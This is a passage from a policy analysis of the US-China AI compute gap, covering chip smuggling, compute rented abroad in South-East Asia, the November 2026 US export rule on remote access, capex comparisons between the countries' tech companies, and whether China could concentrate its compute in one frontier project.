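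The combined range is narrower than either method's range because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel their errors. These two estimates aren't fully independent, though. Epoch thinks some chips likely appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, because ChinaTalk counted fewer smuggled chips and assumed that more of them were H100s. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s.

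Smuggling may be getting harder. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and on 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Nvidia's board also set up an export compliance committee after a scandal over its links to Megaspeed, during which Jensen Huang briefly stepped down as chief executive.

### Renting abroad

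In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The text did not expressly mention renting, and companies concluded that Chinese firms could lawfully rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

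South-East Asia built data centres to meet the demand. By May 2026 the large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity on contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Epoch tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the compute at those sites, ChinaTalk reports. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

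Estimates of how much of China's compute is rented range from a fifth to more than a third. Most of the difference is in the denominator:

| Estimate | Rented compute | Total it belongs to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.85 million, all compute | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, autumn 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million, all compute | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | 6 million, all compute | 20% |
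| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | 3.6 million, usable for frontier training | 33% |

The Straits Times puts the rented share of China's compute at "nearly a third" and quotes an estimate of about 30% from Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, but doesn't explain what either figure includes. The best estimate for all of China's compute is a fifth to a quarter. For training the most advanced models, a third is a better estimate, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones.

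ChinaTalk's April estimate was probably too high. It now finds that overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Subtracting those from the October total of 1.2 million leaves about 500,000 at the start of the year, half the April estimate.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on renting computing power, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

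National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The provisions also cover access through intermediaries and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If a data centre can't or won't identify its customers, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

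The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American buyers if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. It ends a system that let foundries certify for themselves that chips for Chinese designers fell outside the controls. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to Chinese companies in response.

Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. BIS will decide case by case and hasn't published any criteria.

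This leaves a great deal to the judgment of the officials who apply the rule. They don't require a licence application for compute that a Chinese company uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS says that the exemption covers ranking and filtering content but not generating it. The same chips can do either, so someone would have to check how they are being used.

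For now, the rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Other customers may turn to middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, or to local companies with no obvious Chinese ties.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

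BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. ChinaTalk questions whether Commerce will, given that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, a long-standing advocate of chip sales to China.

Even so, before the licensing deadline, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia. By late November the region had more capacity than it could rent out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

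### How long a delay?

ChinaTalk has modelled how long the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. Its headline estimate is six months, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

That result depends mainly on the share of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, which ChinaTalk calls effective reach. Each additional ten percentage points of reach delays China by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028, and uncertainty about reach explains about half the spread in the results.

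The rule's reach depends on how much rented compute it covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how much leaks through intermediaries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS approves 20% of that, and 30% of the rest leaks. The reach is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 53%, which gives a delay of about six months. A single administrative decision, such as a generous reading of the recommender exemption that cut coverage to 50%, could lower the reach to 28% and the delay to about three months.

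A six-month delay would leave China with only about a quarter less compute at any given date, at the growth rate the Institute for Progress expected before the rule. ChinaTalk also stresses that the model measures compute, and that the resulting gap in AI capabilities is likely to be narrower.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 2.8 million of them rented abroad. If world sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, the total sold will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 to about 125 million by the end of 2027. The United States would have about 90 million of them if it kept its 72% share.

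| Case for the end of 2027 | Chinese compute | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress forecast, without the new rule | 8.8 million | 10 to 1 |
| The rule stops half of the rented compute | 7.4 million | 12 to 1 |
| The rule stops all of it | 6.0 million | 15 to 1 |

If the world total grew more slowly and only doubled in 2027, the ratio without the rule would be about eight to one, still slightly higher than in late 2026.

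The Chinese figure looks optimistic even apart from the rule. The Institute expected American-designed chips to make up about 65% of the total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the rented chips leaves 2.9 million H100-equivalents inside China, about twice what legal imports and smuggling had supplied by autumn 2026. Reaching that number would require many H200s or much more smuggling.

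Epoch is more pessimistic about Huawei, and thinks that with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can offer Huawei, and by 2028 that gap should shrink to 11 times. But Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives an overall gap of about 200 to one in 2026 and 100 to one in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

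A large increase in Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since their share can rise simply because foreign chips disappear. The Swiss bank UBS thinks they could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. The research firm TrendForce expects their share to rise from 45% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2026, while their shipments grow by 83%, Tom's Hardware reports. For every 100 chips sold in China in 2025, Chinese companies sold 45, and on this forecast they would sell about 82 in 2026. If those 82 made up 90% of the market, total sales would have fallen to about 91.

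A forecast by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur also implies a wider gap for the next few years. They expect China's AI computing capacity to grow by 88% in 2026 and by an average of about 50% a year from 2025 to 2030, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The US–China ratio will rise as long as American compute grows faster than that.

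### What could narrow the gap in the 2030s

A political decision to let China import more advanced chips would increase its compute fastest. CFR estimated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A future agreement between Washington and Beijing could have a similar effect.

Without imports, China needs to improve its own chipmaking. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease first, as CXMT expands towards 2030. Processors will then be the main constraint, and they will be harder to improve. Epoch doubts that China will produce its own versions of the most advanced lithography machines before 2030. Until it does, SMIC will probably be unable to make chips with transistors packed more densely than in a 5-nanometre process, which TSMC has already surpassed.

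Huawei hopes to get around this with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. Its first AI chip to use the method should arrive in 2030. But Nvidia plans to stack circuits in 2028 on a much denser process, which would give its chip nearly four times as many transistors in the same area as Huawei's 2028 chip. Stacking can close the gap only if Huawei keeps adding layers faster than Nvidia does.

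China's ability to do any of this depends on the chipmaking equipment it can buy now. Feith told the Senate that China still imports enormous volumes of it from Japan, the Netherlands and American firms' overseas operations. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict those sales. In the long run the bill could matter more than the rule on renting, because each machine China buys can make chips for years.

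The gap could also narrow because American growth slows. Growth of 2.5-fold a year can't continue indefinitely, and a war that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off most of the supply at once. Even with faster growth in Chinese compute, catching up would take time. If the ratio were ten to one in 2030, and Chinese compute then grew by 80% a year while American compute grew by 40%, the ratio would take almost three years to return to five to one and about nine to reach parity.

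## What does each side spend, and what does scarce hardware do to spending?

The four largest American spenders expect to invest about $730 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. That is five to eight times as much as China's leading technology companies. The gap in the compute they buy is probably wider, because Chinese companies pay more for each unit, and in 2025 some of them had money for chips that they couldn't buy. China's plentiful electricity makes inferior chips more practical to use, but it doesn't increase the number of chips available.

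### Capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Liu (2025) reports in *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* that UBS Securities estimated spending by leading Chinese internet companies at 400 billion yuan ($56.6 billion). UBS called this about a tenth of the American level, but it is closer to a seventh of $410 billion.

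The same four American companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the total of their October guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

The Chinese total is harder to establish because ByteDance, the biggest spender, is private. It spent about $25 billion in 2025 and has discussed spending up to $70 billion in 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which publish their results, spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Tencent and Alibaba together spent another 132 billion yuan in the third quarter. If those two spend the same in the fourth, the three companies' total for the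 year will be at least $70 billion.

Adding ByteDance brings the Chinese total to $95 billion if its spending didn't grow, or $140 billion if it spends the full amount it discussed. The four American companies would then spend 5.2 to 7.7 times as much. SemiAnalysis expected the four Chinese companies to spend about $100 billion, according to *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

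Financial firms get similar results. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* gives estimates for both years by Capital Group, an investment manager. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports that the rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion in 2026. Rhodium's total also includes Huawei and the state telecoms operators. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports the widest count, by a team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank.

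| Estimate | Year | US ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Group | 2025 | 425 | 57 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Capital Group | 2026 | 791 | 118 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Moody's | 2026 | 785 | 140 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | 800 | 139 | 5.8 to 1 |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | 2026 | 840 | 220 | 3.8 to 1 |

The think tank's Chinese figure includes $60 billion for training and running models, which is not capex. If its American figure covers capex alone, the comparable Chinese figure is $160 billion and the ratio is 5.3 to one.

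Capex is an imperfect measure of spending on AI compute. It includes some investment that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capex in the third quarter. Capex also leaves out most rent, which matters more for China. ByteDance rents nearly all its data-centre space, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), SemiAnalysis's survey of more than 1,000 Chinese facilities.

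The company totals also leave out government money. Beijing plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026). That averages $59 billion a year, about two-fifths of Rhodium's total for 2026. Some of it may go through the telecoms operators that Rhodium already counts, so adding the two figures could overstate China's spending.

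### What a dollar buys

How much compute a country buys depends on how much it spends and what it pays per unit. For 2025, the AI Futures Project cited reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips. The group tentatively estimated that sanctions had raised Chinese companies' compute costs by 60%. If they would otherwise have paid American prices, the United States was buying 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute. If that continued, the ratio of installed compute would gradually move from five to one towards 6.4 to one.

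The same calculation for 2026 is only illustrative because the available figures cover all data-centre spending, not just chips. Multiplying Rhodium's spending ratio of 5.8 by 1.6 gives about nine to one, but a chip shortage doesn't raise construction costs. According to a Brookings estimate in IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, a typical 200-megawatt AI campus in the United States costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If equipment costs 60% more in China and everything else costs the same, the whole campus costs 41% more. If everything else costs half as much, the campus costs 25% more.

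However, Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that Chinese-made chips require two to four times as much capex per unit of compute as imported ones, 聯合新聞網 reports. The last row of the table assumes that half the money buys compute at three times the American cost and the rest at 1.6 times.

| Assumption about Chinese costs (illustrative) | Cost per unit, US = 1 | Ratio of compute bought in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
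| Equipment costs 60% more, everything else half as much | 1.25 | 7 to 1 |
| Equipment costs 60% more, everything else the same | 1.41 | 8 to 1 |
| Everything costs 60% more | 1.6 | 9 to 1 |
| Half the money buys Chinese chips at 3 times the cost | 2.1 | 12 to 1 |

Twelve to one looks too high when roughly checked against estimates of installed compute. These imply that the United States added about 18 million H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026 and Chinese users gained 1.8 to 3.7 million, depending on the source, so the ratio is between five and ten to one. It could be as low as five to one partly because Chinese companies use rented chips that someone else paid for.

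### When there are no chips to buy

Besides facing higher prices, Chinese companies at times couldn't get the chips they wanted at a price they would pay, so they left the money unspent.

Tencent is the clearest example of scarce hardware holding down spending. Tencent (2025) reported capex of 13.0 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier. It had 102 billion yuan of net cash, so it could have afforded more. Rhodium attributes the low spending to difficulty in obtaining AI chips. Tencent said at the time that the shortage was holding back its cloud business because it used its chips for its own needs before renting any out, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

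A year later, Tencent's quarterly capex was 81.4 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2025. This was partly because more chips were available. In August, management had said AI spending would rise further in the second half of the year as more Chinese-designed chips became available, according to Primary Ignition's *Tencent Q2 2026 Revenue Tops Estimates, but Profit Misses* (2026).

The 81.4 billion figure understates the change because Tencent also made large advance payments for compute, which companies record outside capex. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without those payments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. The payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capex.

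Alibaba had more ways around the shortage because it designs its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, and Rhodium found that its spending did not fall in the same way. Its capex reached 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up 60% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

Some money went into buildings before there were enough chips to fill them. Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Much of the empty space is in older, smaller sites built for ordinary servers, so companies can't simply fill it with large AI clusters.

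Now that more chips are available, money is becoming a limit. Tencent had net debt of 13.7 billion yuan at the end of September 2026. It expects capex to stay near its current peak through 2027 and fall from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might cut its capex and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*.

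Smaller developers have less money to draw on. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, 2026, *China’s AI financing gap*). American companies are also using up their cash, but they can borrow far more easily. Five of them borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds, while China's AI companies depend more on bank loans and selling shares.

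### Why more money mostly raises prices

If Beijing doubled the money available for chips, Chinese companies would compete for much the same supply, and most of the extra money would go into higher prices.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price goes up by 1%. Total spending is price multiplied by quantity, and quantity is proportional to the price raised to the power e. So when spending doubles, the price rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+e)) and the quantity by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e)).

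| Elasticity (illustrative) | Change in price when spending doubles | Change in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | +100% | None |
| 0.25 | +74% | +15% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% |
| 3 | +19% | +68% |

Nobody has published a good estimate of e for AI chips in China. It is probably low over a year, because Huawei's output depends on scarce memory and on factories that take years to build. Smuggling and renting are more flexible, since higher prices attract more sellers, but the November 2026 rule on remote access may reduce the supply of chips to rent. The state's data-centre plan could worsen the shortage. It reserves at least 80% of purchases of technology such as AI chips for Chinese suppliers, so state buyers will bid for many of the same chips as Alibaba and Tencent.

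Over several years, the same high prices help pay for new factories. Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2025 that Chinese companies had traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capex on foreign chips, according to Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China’s AI capabilities*. At 50%, that share of Rhodium's total for 2026 would be about $70 billion. The Chinese semiconductor industry invested $45.7 billion in 2025, and Goldman expects it to invest $82.2 billion in 2030, according to El Cronista's *China le disputa a Estados Unidos los semiconductores*. Spending that adds few chips in 2026 may therefore add more in the early 2030s, if the chipmakers can get the equipment they need.

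### Electricity in place of better chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips in one system to compete with Nvidia's best server. Goldman expects Huawei's systems to grow to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and 15,488 by the end of 2027. A well-connected cluster can run a large model that would be impractical on scattered machines, so linking chips this way partly solves the networking problem, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

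Linking chips this way uses a lot of silicon wafer and memory, which are scarce in China. The AI Futures Project estimated that the CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer and memory area to match the Nvidia server's compute and memory bandwidth. The group thought this might double the manufacturing cost, and that the penalty could grow once Huawei had to rely on Chinese wafers and memory. Chip production also limits how many systems Huawei can build. The 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 would fill about 180 of the 8,192-chip systems.

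Electricity is the one input China can use freely. Goldman found that Chinese chips deliver only 10% to 30% as much compute per watt as imported ones. At 20%, Chinese chips would need a gigawatt to match a 200-megawatt campus of imported ones. At American prices, buildings and power infrastructure for that gigawatt would cost about $13 billion, more than the entire 200-megawatt campus, chips included. Building is much cheaper and faster in China. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under twelve months, largely free of power constraints, labour shortages and public protests. China's national grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

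Cheap power lets China run chips that an American company might reject for using too much power, and keep old chips running for longer. But China could double its data-centre power and still be short of chips, because extra power adds no compute once every available chip is running. China already has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. The American lead in power is only 2.3 to one, compared with about seven to one in AI compute. These power totals include ordinary data centres, and estimates of Chinese capacity vary widely.

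### American bottlenecks

The United States has shortages too. Surging demand for AI has made memory chips scarce and expensive, and companies are also competing for fibre-optic cable, electric power and land, according to Mint. Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft raised its spending plan to $190 billion in the spring of 2026 and attributed about $25 billion of it to higher component prices, so about 13% of the budget covers price increases rather than additional equipment. Rising component prices also contributed to Meta's larger budget, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

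Higher memory prices don't necessarily narrow the gap, because Chinese buyers face them too. Power and grid connections are a more specifically American problem. The Brookings scenario assumes that by 2032 developers will complete about 183 of the 509 gigawatts of American data centres planned or announced.

Delays have so far cut spending only slightly. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its expected capex for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon, Google and Meta still expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending could reach a trillion dollars.

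A worse power shortage would slow the growth of the American lead but not stop it. On current trends, the United States would have about 90 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, ten times what China would have without the new rule. If power shortages left idle a quarter of the chips the United States adds after October 2026, it would have about 75 million running, and the ratio would be between eight and nine to one. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect energy to be a big obstacle by 2027 or 2028, because companies need power only for the chips they can get.

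### Has scarcity made Chinese companies more efficient?

UBS observed that Chinese companies had built models of similar performance on about a tenth of the American capex. This is weak evidence that engineers with few chips learn to use them better, because most capex has little to do with training any particular model. It pays for serving customers, for cloud businesses and for buildings that will last decades. A company with fewer users needs less of all these, however efficient its researchers are. Performance wasn't quite equal either. An August 2026 review by the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT 2026) cited an Epoch AI comparison that put Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones.

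The famous training costs are no better as evidence. Early reports put the cost of training DeepSeek's model at $6 million, while later analysis put the company's real cost closer to $1.6 billion. The smaller figure covers little more than chip time for a final training run and excludes earlier experiments and the purchase of hardware. The AI Futures Project also found that Western models released around the same time as DeepSeek's R1 probably offered better performance for their price. The Chinese start-up Moonshot reportedly trained a model for $4.6 million in 2025, but setting that against the billions American companies spend again compares a training run with a company's budget.

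Tencent has given more direct evidence about inference, though it has an interest in reassuring investors. Two days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, the company told analysts that its more efficient models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. It didn't expect much damage to its cloud revenue. On the same call, its president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would probably slow the development of its next model. If both statements are right, Tencent has found ways to serve customers with less compute but still needs advanced chips for training.

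American companies have strong reasons to economise too. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, because it is currently very expensive to run. So when a Chinese company becomes more efficient, export controls aren't necessarily the cause. Scarcity may even slow such gains, because researchers with fewer spare chips can test fewer new algorithms.

Chinese developers clearly do good work with limited hardware, but the claim that the limits made them better is still mostly a guess. A convincing study would compare Chinese and American models trained with similar amounts of compute, before and after the controls began to have an effect, and would account for what each developer had copied from others. No independent study appears to have done this.

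## Can China make up for a smaller total by concentrating it?

A single developer trains each frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so the compute that developer can use matters more than the national total. If China had put two-thirds of its compute into one project in late 2026, that project would have been at a disadvantage of about two to one against the leading American laboratory, compared with about seven to one between the two countries. There was no public sign of such a project. China's chips belong to many companies and local governments, different makes are hard to combine, and more and more of the chips are used to serve customers. American compute is also becoming more concentrated.

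### Two versions of the argument

CSIS compares the problem to nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need as many weapons as its rival. On this view, China only needs enough chips for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs to train, and the largest American runs had reached about 100,000 when CSIS was writing. 100,000 chips is about 2% of the 4.6 million accelerators CSIS expected China to have by the end of 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, a run on 500,000 H100s would take about a quarter of China's supply. CSIS expects the strategy to fail around 2030 if a single frontier model then needs millions of chips.

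Matching a laboratory takes more compute than matching its largest training run, though. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A developer that has enough compute for the final run but only a few experiments will have trouble working out what to train.

The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by comparing all the compute each project has. Its reasoning amounts to a simple formula:

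Project ratio = national ratio × (leading American project's share of US compute ÷ Chinese project's share of Chinese compute)

The group's national shares of the world's compute are 75% for the United States and 15% for China. An American company with 15% to 20% of the world's compute therefore has 20% to 27% of the American total. China would pool 10 of its 15 percentage points, or 67% of its total. The project ratio is then between 1.5 (5 × 20/67) and 2 (5 × 27/67).

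Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that China concentrates its compute about three times as much as the United States does. The group considers this assumption generous to China, along with its assumptions that pooling starts in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027, and that enforcement of chip controls does not get tougher.

### The arithmetic in late 2026

China now has about 10% of the world's compute, so pooling two-thirds of it would give one project 6.7%. If the leading American project has 15% to 20%, its advantage would be between 2.3 and 3 to one.

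Epoch's estimates for individual American laboratories allow a more direct comparison. The last row is ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China.

| User | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
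| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All Chinese users | 2.85 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Two-thirds of the Chinese total is 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had, so in theory China could have assembled the world's largest AI project at the end of 2025.

OpenAI has probably pulled ahead since then. Forecasts of its data-centre capacity suggest its compute would roughly quadruple in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would have had about 5.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of October. That is about 12% of all AI compute ever sold, and more than the 4.6 million the Institute for Progress estimates for all of China. This table compares OpenAI's 5.5 million with a Chinese project at several possible sizes.

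| Share of Chinese compute in one project | Institute for Progress total (4.6 million) | Same, without rented chips (3.6 million) | ChinaTalk total (6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.8 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Half | 2.4 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| One-third | 3.6 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| One-tenth | 12 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The middle column is the most relevant to a national project, because Beijing can't requisition chips in Malaysia.

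If serving users still takes about half of OpenAI's compute, as it did in 2025, the company has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for research and training. A Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of the Institute's total would have 3.1 million, and could use all of them for research if it had no customers. In this best case for concentration, China would be level with OpenAI or slightly ahead.

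Concentrating chips on one project would leave fewer to serve Chinese users. ChinaTalk's count of workloads implied that serving those users required about 431,000 H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. China's daily consumption of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*. If the number of chips needed grew in proportion, inference took about 1.7 million by June, leaving 2.9 million of the autumn total for everything else. This estimate is rough because newer models may need less compute per token and some inference, such as video recommendation, doesn't depend on tokens. Still, a project that took 3.1 million chips would cut into existing services.

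The conflict is likely to get worse. Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a Chinese research centre for the information industry, expects inference to take up 85% of China's AI computing capacity, according to Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. The remaining 15% of the autumn 2026 total would be 700,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what OpenAI probably has for research.

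### Who has China's chips?

Epoch AI's estimates for individual laboratories cover only American ones so far, so nobody can say with confidence how large the leading Chinese project is. The available evidence suggests that no Chinese developer has nearly as much compute as OpenAI.

Large internet companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have much of China's compute, but they also use it for shopping, advertising, video and cloud customers. The start-ups behind several of China's best models have far less. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of world compute in 2025, about a fifteenth of China's share. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the leading Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

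China appears to spread its training compute thinly. ChinaTalk estimates that it has 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, spread across five large companies, ten mid-sized laboratories, five state or military-linked developers, and work on video models and self-driving cars. OpenAI alone had nearly seven times that total for research and training at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate could easily be too low.

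Local governments and state companies have built many more centres. Pogled.info reports that China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026. Ten thousand Huawei chips equal only about 5,600 H100s. Many centres are smaller and serve local needs. One in Lichuan, a mountain city with cheap hydropower, is used for tourism, government services and satellite data, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies among the wasteful parts of China's industrial policy.

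### The national computing network

Beijing launched a programme in 2022 to connect these centres, partly so that customers in the crowded east could use data centres in the west, where power is cheap. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that by June 2026 China had built more than 70 high-capacity corridors between computing hubs and other regions, and had approved 17 regional nodes for exchanging computing capacity. The same article puts the country's total AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops, but the network can't direct all of it to one task.

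Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, described the network's progress in July 2026 in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). He divided the work into three stages:

1. **Cataloguing.** A single database, updated in real time, now lists about 70% of China's computing resources.
2. **Coordination.** Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks within companies or between firms that choose to cooperate.
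3. **Full pooling.** Tasks will move freely between providers, without users knowing where the work happens. Gao thinks this could take one or two decades.

The network can therefore show where many of China's chips are, but it can't yet combine them to work on the same model. On 26 November three government bodies published a roadmap for 2030 that still lists a national platform for monitoring and scheduling computing resources as something to build, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026).

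China's draft $295 billion data-centre plan could give the state more direct control over chips. State telecoms companies would run most of the centres and link them by 2028, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*. The companies would have to use mostly Chinese chips, so the shortage of those chips would limit the centres' computing power too.

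### Why scattered chips are hard to combine

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of data. All the groups then combine their adjustments to the model's parameters before starting the next batch. The faster chips therefore have to wait for the slowest, and all of them have to wait while the network carries the adjustments between groups.

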